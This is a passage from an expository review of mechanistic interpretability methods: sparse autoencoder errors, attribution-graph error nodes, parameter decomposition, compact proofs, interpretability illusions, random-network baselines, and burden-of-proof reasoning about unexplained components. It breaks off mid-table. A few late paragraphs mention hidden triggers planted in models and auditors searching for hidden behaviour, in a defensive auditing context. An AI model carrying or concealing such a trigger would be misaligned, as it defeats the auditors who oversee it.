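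The reply also gives no reason to think that the errors are harmless. The new baseline showed that other changes of the same size, in directions that real activations take, do about as much damage as the SAE's errors. The errors may therefore be ordinary, but the comparison doesn't reduce the damage they do.

The size of an error is not a reliable guide to its effect. Lee and Heimersheim examined SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs typically leave a larger error, but it affects the output less.

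An SAE may miss some things that its error vector doesn't contain either. GPT-2's output barely changes when a researcher moves an activation slightly away from its real value, and starts to change faster only when the activation moves further. Researchers have tried to build artificial activations with the same property by adding up SAE latents. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that these sums resembled real activations more closely when they copied statistical and geometric properties of the latents, but still lacked the surrounding region where the output barely changes. A list of latents may therefore leave out something about how they combine, even if every latent in it is real.

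### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output on one prompt, and it has to represent whatever the decomposition leaves over. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

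If the features take over from the MLPs entirely, the result is a rough copy of the model. For a small 18-layer model, the best copy chose the same next token on half the test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had limited the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.) To study a particular prompt, they need something closer, so they build a local copy in two steps:

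1. They fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at the values they had on that prompt.
2. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it. This difference becomes an error node.

The error nodes guarantee that the local copy reproduces every activation and logit exactly, so the match doesn't measure the quality of the features. Even a transcoder that output zero everywhere would produce an exact match, since its error nodes would contain the MLPs' entire output. Ameisen and colleagues likewise warn that an exact match in outputs doesn't guarantee that the copy uses the same mechanisms as the original model.

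Error nodes have connections going out but none coming in. If a researcher traces an answer back through the graph and finds that an error node contributes part of a feature's activation, they can't trace that part any further. The error node may depend on a word in the prompt, on another feature or on both, but the graph records only its value.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. (This "completeness" is different from the test for backups described earlier.) The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. If every node receives 80% of its input from features or tokens, a path of two steps keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence, and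 a path of four steps keeps only 41%.

For one example prompt, the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the gap. In a different comparison, paths averaged 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

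Readers usually see a smaller graph than the one these scores describe, because the full graph can have millions of connections. For a prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes gave 0.87, and keeping 27 gave 0.58. Discarded nodes count as error in these scores, so the unexplained part of a small graph includes both what the transcoder missed and what the researchers removed to make the graph readable.

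An error node also stays constant when a researcher changes a feature, although the real remainder would probably change too. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of such changes in the local copy and the original model. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors cause much of the difference in size.

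These graphs are therefore better evidence that a mechanism is present than that one is absent. A path through named features gives a researcher a specific prediction to test by changing those features in the original model. If the graph has no feature for some kind of reasoning, that reasoning may still take place in the error nodes.

The forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines what error nodes contribute to a particular task. Gemma 2 2B had to choose a verb that agrees with "girls" in sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate". At the last token, the researchers replaced the SAEs' errors in the residual stream with their averages in all but the last two layers. This reduced the circuit's performance to 13%, on a scale where 0% is a fully ablated model and 100% is the intact one. Restoring a feature for plural subjects at layer 18 made no difference, but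 restoring as few as three features from layers 16 to 21 fully reversed the drop.

The errors may contain half-finished versions of features that later SAEs recognise, ordinary features that the earlier SAEs missed, or corrections for the SAEs' own mistakes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers restored the later features to their values in the intact run, and those values already include whatever the errors contributed. No set of restored features made up for ablating the error in the last layer. The researchers present the results as preliminary.

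### Splitting the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders describe activations, so nothing forces their parts to add up to the model. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a version of it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). If W stands for all the weights, the method looks for components that satisfy

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

Each component assigns a number, often zero, to every weight in the network. If the components with known roles assign 2.0 to a weight whose real value is 2.1, other components have to supply the missing 0.1. Training also favors simple components and a decomposition in which the model needs only a few of them on any one input.

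In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey test directly whether a component is unnecessary. For each input, a small network estimates the importance of every component on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1, runs the altered model, and penalises any change in the output. A component with an importance of 0 can therefore be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1, while other components are scaled by different factors at the same time.

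Scaling the unnecessary components by different factors is a harder test than deleting them all at once. Suppose two components contribute +4 and −4 to a logit on some input. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look inert. But multiplying the first by 0.25 and the second by 0.75 makes their total contribution 1 − 3 = −2, which reveals that they were cancelling each other out.

The components add up to the original weights, but that doesn't explain what each component does. The weight of 2.1 could equally be split into 1.0 + 1.1, and only the other requirements favour one split over another. A decomposition might also produce a few components with clear roles and many without, so that the remainder becomes a list of unexplained components. This is still an improvement because, unlike an SAE's error, each component is a fixed change to the weights that a researcher can test on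 any input. Training enforces the sum through a penalty, so it may hold only approximately, and any difference has to count as another component. The first tests used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

### Proofs and the worst case

All of these methods let a researcher report a remainder and continue. Proving something about the model also requires showing that the remainder cannot invalidate the result. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes such a proof as a pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would hurt performance most, rather than with zero or the mean.

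Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Two other parts of the computation don't seem to matter. One adjusts attention according to a number's position, and setting it to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. The other is the direct path, which takes the last number to the output without going through the attention head.

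There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so Gross and colleagues could prove the exact accuracy by running a model on all of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so they looked for compact proofs, which use an explanation of the model to check far fewer cases. The table gives a few of the 102 strategies they tried, with the average accuracy each one guaranteed.

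| Strategy | Operations, approximately | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's paths and assume the worst order of numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Treat more of the computation separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error of that approximation | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The models and their true accuracy are the same in every row. The guarantee falls because each shortcut leaves something unchecked, and the proof has to allow for the worst effect the unchecked part could have. In the last row, a crude limit on one part of the direct path reduces the guarantee to the equivalent of about 57 inputs out of 16.8 million, even though that path contributes almost nothing to performance.

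The difficulty grows when several small errors combine. Suppose a model has 100 errors of at most 0.01 each and gives the right answer as long as their sum stays below 0.5. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 0.1, so the model is almost always right. But the proof fails because it must allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up to 1.0.

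Errors can grow even faster when matrices are multiplied together. The attention scores in these models come from a product of four matrices. The main pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so an approximation that keeps only that pattern is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee of accuracy useless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but a compact proof is meant to save that computation.

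Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless noise, and consider it a major obstacle to proofs about larger models. A better explanation helps, and the guarantees tended to be tighter for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. But they suspect that why small errors don't build up across layers often has no short explanation. They suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. This would require assuming something about how the unexplained parts behave together, such as that they are uncorrelated unless someone shows otherwise.

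## Functions attributed by mistake

A researcher who assumes that every unexplained component has a function will sometimes attribute a function to one that has none. Several of the main interpretability methods make this mistake easy, because they can produce a plausible explanation of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe can read a variable from a layer that doesn't use it, though researchers often take the probe's success as evidence that the layer does. The token's embedding remains part of the residual stream, so much of what a probe can read from the embedding stays readable in later layers. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a probe on its last layer can tell nouns from verbs. The model may never use that distinction, since the probe will succeed if the embeddings of nouns and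 verbs differ and no layer erases the difference.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found in 2021 that models can encode linguistic properties their training task doesn't require. Erasure experiments like Jiang's, described earlier, test whether a model uses a property it encodes.

### Selectivity and importance

A neuron that responds to only one kind of input looks as if it must matter for that input. For image classifiers, researchers have measured this with

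selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average on all the others. Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers in 2018 and found that selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell.

A neuron's selectivity depends on what activates it, but its importance also depends on how the network uses its output. Suppose neuron S averages 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.1 on all other pictures, a selectivity of 0.8, while neuron T averages 0.6 and 0.4, a selectivity of 0.2. If the score for "dog" includes S with a weight of 0.01 and T with a weight of 1, deleting S lowers that score by an average of 0.009 on pictures of dogs, and deleting T lowers it by 0.6.

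The same gap appears in attention heads. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, followed several types of head through training. In two models, removing the heads that attend to the start of the text harmed the model about 2 billion training tokens before those heads developed their attention pattern. At one stage of training, previous-token heads had a sharp pattern, but removing them had no detectable effect. The second finding is a null result, so it doesn't rule out an effect that the test missed, but the first shows that a head can matter before its attention pattern develops.

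### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also yield labels for parts of networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

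| Version | Weights between embedding and output | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | random, with the trained mean and variance | trained |
| Fully randomised | random, with the trained mean and variance | random |
| Before training | initial values | initial values |
| Noise control | trained | new random vector at every token |

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents from each SAE, based on text that activated the latent. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the latent. The score is an AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

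In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. The interpretability score also changed little with the quality of the SAE. When Heap and colleagues trained much smaller SAEs on a Pythia model with a billion parameters, reconstruction got clearly worse but the interpretability scores stayed similar.

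The noise control suggests why random networks score so well. In a random network, each occurrence of a word still enters as the same vector, and an SAE can find it again further up. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths have not, so the output is still a sum of a few directions. In the noise control, a word has no consistent vector, so there is nothing to find.

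The latents fit this account. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased from layer to layer, and some latents that responded to several different tokens still had accurate explanations. Latents in the randomised models mostly remained specific to one or a few tokens.

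The label "papers" correctly describes what activates the latent, but it would be a mistake to infer a function from it. A random transformer can't predict text, so its parts can't contribute to that ability. They also have no selected-effect function, because no training has shaped them.

Heap and colleagues mention some evidence against their result. In an earlier study of one-layer transformers, the scores did separate trained from random models, and in a study of models that play chess, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained ones. They reply that useful concepts in language are rare in any given text, so even simple statistics of the text resemble concepts, and that this need not be true of chess. They tested one family of models on one text collection, and they don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. Their comparison also can't include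 loss recovered, the usual measure of an SAE's effect on the model, because a random model predicts badly with or without the SAE. The result therefore weakens the case for using average interpretability scores as evidence of function, but it doesn't show how many latents in a trained model have a function.

### The dead salmon and the random baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to track the photographs. They had tested each small region separately and, to show how false alarms arise, had not corrected for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 regions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will look active even if none are. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers misunderstood the study because its only figure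 shows the results before correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a harder form. In a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, some summary measures of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove that result, but it would not help when a probe on a random network does much better than guessing, because that effect is real and only its interpretation is wrong.

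The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If T is the score on the trained network, and k of B random networks score at least T, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are barely enough for a test at the 5% level.

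The paper applies this to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Task | Model | Against a simple baseline | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all layers better | no layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | all layers better | only middle layers better |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | all layers better | final layers better |

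For the third task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. Most of what a probe detects in the upper layers is therefore already present in the embeddings of the names.

BERT's advantage over random networks on sentiment grew in the later layers, so the sentiment result is not evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information.

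The baseline tests whether training added the information, not whether the model uses it. A model could learn to represent something during training and no longer need it. It could also depend entirely on information that random layers would have preserved, such as the identity of the current word. The paper calls the test a low bar and points out that several incompatible explanations of the same network can all beat the random baseline.

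### Patching along a direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can change a model's output in exactly the expected way by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers can therefore attribute the wrong function to a part even when they intervene on the model, which should be safer than probing because the output has to change.

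The problem arises when a researcher patches a direction instead of a whole component. Let h be the activation on the current input, h_s the activation on a source input, and v a direction of length 1. The patch replaces only the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h + (h_s · v − h · v)v

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden values, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and

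output = 2 × H2 + H3

H1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. H2 would affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only H3 passes the number from the input to the output.

Now suppose the current input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table shows the result of several patches.

| What the researcher copies from the source | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
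|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H1 and H2 together | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| the direction halfway between H1 and H2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch works as follows:

1. The two inputs differ by 4 along H1 and not at all along H2.
2. The mixed direction picks up this difference from H1, and the patch spreads it over both values, adding 2 to each.
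3. The output counts H2 twice, so it rises by 4, from 1 to 5.

The output is the same as if the input had been 5. A researcher who tried only this patch would conclude that the mixed direction carries the number.

Ablating the mixed direction on input x changes the hidden values to x/2, −x/2 and x, so the output drops to 0, which seems to confirm the mistake. The fourth row of the table is a better check. The mixed direction lies entirely within H1 and H2, so if it carried the number, copying both should change the output too.

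This effect can easily occur in MLP layers. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so the neurons' activations can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the layer's output. Researchers also search for directions by optimising for patches that have the desired effect, regardless of how they produce it. On the name-completion task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although that layer contributes very little to the known circuit. They think the same effect explains why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. They also used the method to find a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, so they don't reject it altogether.

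### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion also rejects sound directions. The test patches only the part of a direction that the next layer can read. If this has much less effect than patching the whole direction, Makelov and colleagues suspect an illusion. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to H3, which does carry the number, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the mixed direction, so the sound direction does worse on the test than the misleading one.

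That outcome depends on how the readable part is scaled. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they expect to make the problem worse. In the toy network, however, the output is then 5 for both directions, and the test accepts both. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions here, but copying H1 and H2 together does.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patches in MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas GPT-2 itself gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They read this low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on how far the patch moved the difference between the two names' logits.

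Their last objection is to the word "illusion". The toy network can equally well have two directions within H1 and H2 that contribute x and −x to the output, with H3 adding another x:

x − x + x = x

On this description, the patch changes one of two signals that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair of signals.

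Both descriptions are consistent with the algebra, but H2 is 0 on every input, and the patch sets it to 2. The result therefore shows what the network would do with a value it never produces. Similarly, in the small network described earlier, forcing neuron E to be active changes the answer, although no input can activate it. Neither result shows that the component has a role in normal operation.

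### Heads that are active together

Xu looked for circuits by grouping attention heads that tend to be active together. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight and marked it as high or low for that head. Xu then used a statistical model to group heads whose highs and lows coincided. The heads in such a group may form a circuit, or they may only respond to the same input.

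To tell these apart, Xu set the outputs of a group of heads to zero, then did the same with five random sets of the same size. If the group was a circuit, removing it should raise the loss, lower accuracy and lower the logit of the right token. In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, groups found in artificial and natural text passed this test, though one passed only weakly. For example, removing a group of ten heads from OLMo 1B raised the loss on natural text by 1.44 and cut accuracy from 28% to 10%, while removing the random sets slightly lowered the loss.

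The failure occurred in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Xu first grouped the heads using all the natural texts and found almost nothing. Xu then sorted the texts into four sets by which blocks processed them. In one set of 637 texts, the groups of heads matched known types of head with a score of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten random divisions of the texts scored at most 0.15. The pattern was therefore unlikely to be a sampling accident, and Xu chose a group of 22 heads to test.

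| Change in loss | 22 chosen heads | Random sets of 22, average |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the set | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| Other texts | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Removing the heads lowered the loss, most of all on the texts where they were not supposed to matter. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise.

The heads are evidently not the circuit that Xu predicted, but the data don't establish that they are noise. Removing the brakes that Gao and Gao found also improves the average score, even though those brakes have a function. The other measures are mixed too. On the 637 texts, the logit of the right token fell by 1.52. Xu counts this as another effect in the wrong direction, although a fall was the predicted result for a real circuit.

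The two results are compatible because loss depends on the right token's logit relative to all the others:

loss = log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_n) − z_right

If every logit falls by the same amount, the loss and the model's probabilities don't change. In OLMoE, the first term must have fallen by about 2.17, more than the right token's logit did. This is a reason to doubt Xu's advice that the right token's logit is a more reliable guide than the loss. In one of the ordinary models, that logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign that later layers made up for the damage, but a general fall in the logits would look much the same.

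Five random sets are also too few for a firm comparison. The formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smallest possible p-value of 1/6 with five sets, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. Xu instead reports distances of up to 52 standard deviations, but five values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

### Which control catches which mistake

No single control would have caught all of these errors. The table lists, for each error, a control that would have exposed it and a prediction that would have failed.

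| Mistaken inference | Control | Prediction that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The layer uses what a probe can read | thorough erasure, compared with erasing random subspaces | erasing the information changes the output |
| A selective neuron is important | removing other neurons from the same layer | removing it does more damage than removing the others |
| A latent with a good label is a learned feature | SAEs on random networks | its label scores better than those from random networks |
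| A direction carries the signal because patching it works | patching the larger component that contains it | the larger patch works too |
| Heads that are active together form a circuit | removing random sets of heads | removal raises the loss |

A researcher who only compared the 22 heads in OLMoE with matched random components would have accepted them, because their effect was much larger than that of any random set. Xu rejected them because the direction of the effect did not match the prediction. Random directions would be an equally poor control for the subspace patch, because an optimiser chose the patched direction for its effect, which would easily exceed theirs. A fairer control is to run the same search on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which similar searches found explanations in random networks too.

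Stating predictions in advance also helps when two labels fit the same data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training text mentions only male doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose masculine words might detect doctors or men, and the training text can't show which. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which an auditor would want to know. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would distinguish the two labels, provided the researcher has stated beforehand what each one predicts.

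Published labels don't always pass such a check. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. That is far more often than chance in a long passage, so the label has some basis. Whether it is accurate depends on how often a head must attend most to the previous token to count as a previous-token head, and researchers should choose that threshold before looking at the passages.

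## Who has to prove what

When a study ends, most components of a large model are still unexplained, and researchers have to decide how to treat them in the meantime. Courts have a similar problem, because a judge has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is incomplete. Philosophers who study argument have borrowed legal ideas about who must supply evidence, how much they must supply, and what everyone should assume until they do.

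### Presumptions and burdens of proof

A presumption is something people take as true until someone gives evidence against it. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, analyses it as an inference from a fact and a rule. In one of his examples, a man who demands compensation for damage to his bicycle has to establish that he owns it, but under Dutch law he can do this by proving that he possesses it. The rule is that people normally own what they possess, so the court presumes he is the owner unless the other side produces evidence that he isn't.

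A court that presumes someone owns a bicycle has not discovered who owns it. Edna Ullman-Margalit, whose account Walton discusses, says such an inference leads only to the conclusion that "a certain fact is presumed", not to a "presumed fact". People use it to decide how to proceed while they lack information.

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and Walton describes three kinds. In a trial for manslaughter, the prosecution must prove that the accused killed the victim and meant to do so. This is the burden of persuasion, and it stays with the prosecution until the end. If the accused claims self-defence, he has an evidential burden, meaning he must produce some evidence, such as a witness who saw the victim with a knife. If another witness then testifies that the accused had time to run away, the accused has a tactical burden, because he will probably lose unless he responds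 to this testimony.

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. A trace of evidence may be enough to raise the issue of self-defence, while many civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than false. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes the view that these standards work well in trials because everyone knows them in advance. Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard for calling a component inert.

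An auditor who wants to show that a model has no hidden behaviour has the burden of persuasion. Suppose she ablates a neuron and sees no change. If she and her colleagues have agreed to presume that a component is inert when removing it changes nothing, then a colleague who thinks this neuron is not inert has to produce evidence, such as an input on which it matters. But the auditor still has to show that the model has no hidden behaviour. Even ten thousand unchallenged presumptions would not be enough, because perhaps nobody has looked for evidence against them.

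### When a failed search is evidence

An argument from ignorance concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the reverse. Logicians traditionally called this a fallacy, but Walton notes that it can be reasonable. If you search a small, well-lit room and see no elephant, you have good evidence that there isn't one.

Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, uses the law of likelihood to work out when a failed search counts. According to this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For a null result, the ratio is

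P(null result if the component doesn't matter) / P(null result if it does)

Suppose a test detects 60% of the components that matter and correctly clears 95% of those that don't. A null result is then about 2.4 times as likely for a component that doesn't matter (0.95) as for one that does (0.40), so it is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. A detected effect is 12 times as likely for a component that matters (0.60) as for one that doesn't (0.05), so it is much stronger evidence that the component matters.

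The ratio can also be 1, which means the result is no evidence at all. This is true of a null result on encyclopedia articles when the question is whether a head matters for code.

Sober's main example is the fossil record. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species would support the view that they share an ancestor, then by the law of likelihood, failing to find one counts against that view, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose the chance of finding such a fossil is 1% if the species share an ancestor and zero if they don't. A failed search then gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, in favor of separate ancestry.

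Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the distant past do treat missing evidence as evidence of absence, even when they were unlikely to find any. He defends the practice as a way to direct further research, because assuming absence gives researchers a framework for examining the other hypotheses the inference depends on. For an ablation, those would include the assumptions that no backup took over and that the test inputs were varied enough. This is a good reason to adopt inertness as a working hypothesis, but not to delete the component, since deleting it ends the investigation.

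### Presuming that a component is inert

One possible rule is to treat an unexplained component as inert until someone shows that it does something. This is a reconstruction of how people often proceed when they study circuits or prune models, since they rarely state it as a principle. The best argument for it has four premises:

1. Researchers can remove a large share of many networks with little measured effect.
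2. If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the one with fewer working parts is better.
3. Nobody can study every component of a large model, and an explanation that included them all would be hardly easier to use than the weights.
4. One experiment can show that a component has an effect, but no number of ordinary tests can show that it never has one. It is fairer to place the burden on the side that can meet it.

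Pruning shows only that components are dispensable, which is too weak to support the rule. The argument from simplicity works only if the smaller explanation fits as well as the larger one. Single ablations can't establish that, as Gao and Gao found with the early heads. Leaving a component's role open also doesn't add a working part to the explanation.

Limited time is a reason to stop studying a component, but it isn't evidence of what the component does. A defender of the rule can accept this and say that "presumed inert" means "set aside for now", which is how Ullman-Margalit understands presumptions in general. The rule would then guide research without describing the model. That is reasonable for a researcher who is trying to explain one behaviour and can return to the component later.

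One experiment can show that a component has a function, but only if someone knows which input to try. Someone who planted a hidden trigger in a model could demonstrate its effect immediately, while an outside auditor might search for years. It is also sometimes possible to prove that a component has no function, because proofs from the weights show that some components are inactive on every input.

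### Presuming that a component has a function

The opposite rule is to treat every unexplained component as functional until someone shows that it isn't. As a general principle, this is also a reconstruction. The closest existing practice is the minimality test by Shi and colleagues, which starts from the assumption that each connection in a circuit matters but doesn't cover components outside the circuit.

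One argument for the rule is that training adjusts weights according to their estimated effect on the loss and often shrinks those that don't help, so a component that remains afterward is probably useful. Researchers have also revised their view of components that looked meaningless, such as entropy neurons and some dense latents. Finally, overlooking a harmful component may be far worse than studying one that does nothing.

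A component can also look meaningless because it is part of a method nobody expected. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face). People would add the numbers and carry, but the model used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Anyone looking for neurons that carry digits would have found none, and might have dismissed the neurons that computed the answer.

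The argument from training is weaker than it looks, because training can leave behind dead neurons and some of the initial randomness. The history of mistakes is also a biased sample, because people write papers about neglected neurons that turned out to matter and seldom about those that didn't. To find out how often dismissed components matter, someone would have to choose some at random and study each one closely. Researchers have also made the opposite mistake, finding convincing labels in networks with random weights.

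Presuming that an unknown component is functional may also set a burden that nobody can meet. If "functional" means having an effect for at least one possible input, ordinary testing can never overturn the presumption. Its defenders can avoid this by specifying the inputs, the measure and the largest effect they would ignore, as in an equivalence test. A challenger can then overturn the presumption for those conditions by showing that the component's effect is negligible.

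The harm that could result from overlooking a component's function is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the component has that function, just as a house is no more likely to catch fire because its owner hasn't insured it.

### Presuming nothing

Researchers could require evidence from anyone who makes a claim about a neuron, whether the claim is that it is inert or that it has a function. If nobody has enough evidence for either claim, anyone can record the neuron's role as unknown without defending a position.

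Some argumentation theorists defend this even-handed rule. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, calls it elegant but notes that many scholars reject it in some cases, because they think certain propositions should stand unless refuted.

In interpretability, the nearest support comes from Lee and colleagues, who want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They don't discuss the burden of proof, so applying their view here extends it. They point out that many supposed functions fail these standards. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several features may seem to control one behaviour. In one case they cite, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to web text.

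A claim that part of a network does nothing should meet the same standards as a claim that it has a function. Another researcher can check on new files whether replacing a neuron's output with its mean raises the average loss on Python files by less than 0.01, but "this neuron does nothing" is too vague to test.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that when a description of a component's role fails its test, either the description is wrong or the researcher has divided the model in the wrong place. A choice between "inert" and "functional" leaves out the second possibility. For example, a neuron might carry a small part of six different mechanisms. A description of that neuron alone would then be of little use, and the researcher should look for better components.

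Developers who presume nothing about a neuron still have to decide whether to delete it or leave it in, and whether to release the model or hold it back. Leaving things as they are can become a presumption of its own. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop whose theory Walton discusses, openly defended a presumption in favour of existing institutions. A developer who releases a model by default while its components remain "unknown" has in effect adopted a presumption without defending it.

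The claim "this model will not help anyone build a weapon" is about what all the model's components do together. Whoever makes it needs evidence that covers the unexplained components, even if they never mention them. Without this requirement, the rule could also reward silence, because a developer could explain 200 components, say nothing about the rest, and seem to need no evidence about them.

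### Letting the rule depend on use

Walton describes a flight on which the pilot asked passengers to fasten their seat belts again. The pilot said he had no evidence of further turbulence but preferred to err on the side of safety. He could reasonably act as if turbulence were coming, without believing it was likely, because passengers could be injured if he didn't ask and a needless request would be only a small nuisance.

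By the same reasoning, the burden of proof for an unexplained component could depend on what someone wants to do. Walton is not writing about neural networks, so this application is also a reconstruction. It assumes that explaining a behaviour, deleting a component and vouching for a model's safety can go wrong in different ways, and that an action that could do more harm should require stronger evidence.

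| Use | What the user has to assume about the unexplained components | Main risk | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a behaviour | together they add little to it on the inputs studied | an incomplete explanation | set them aside after testing them as a group |
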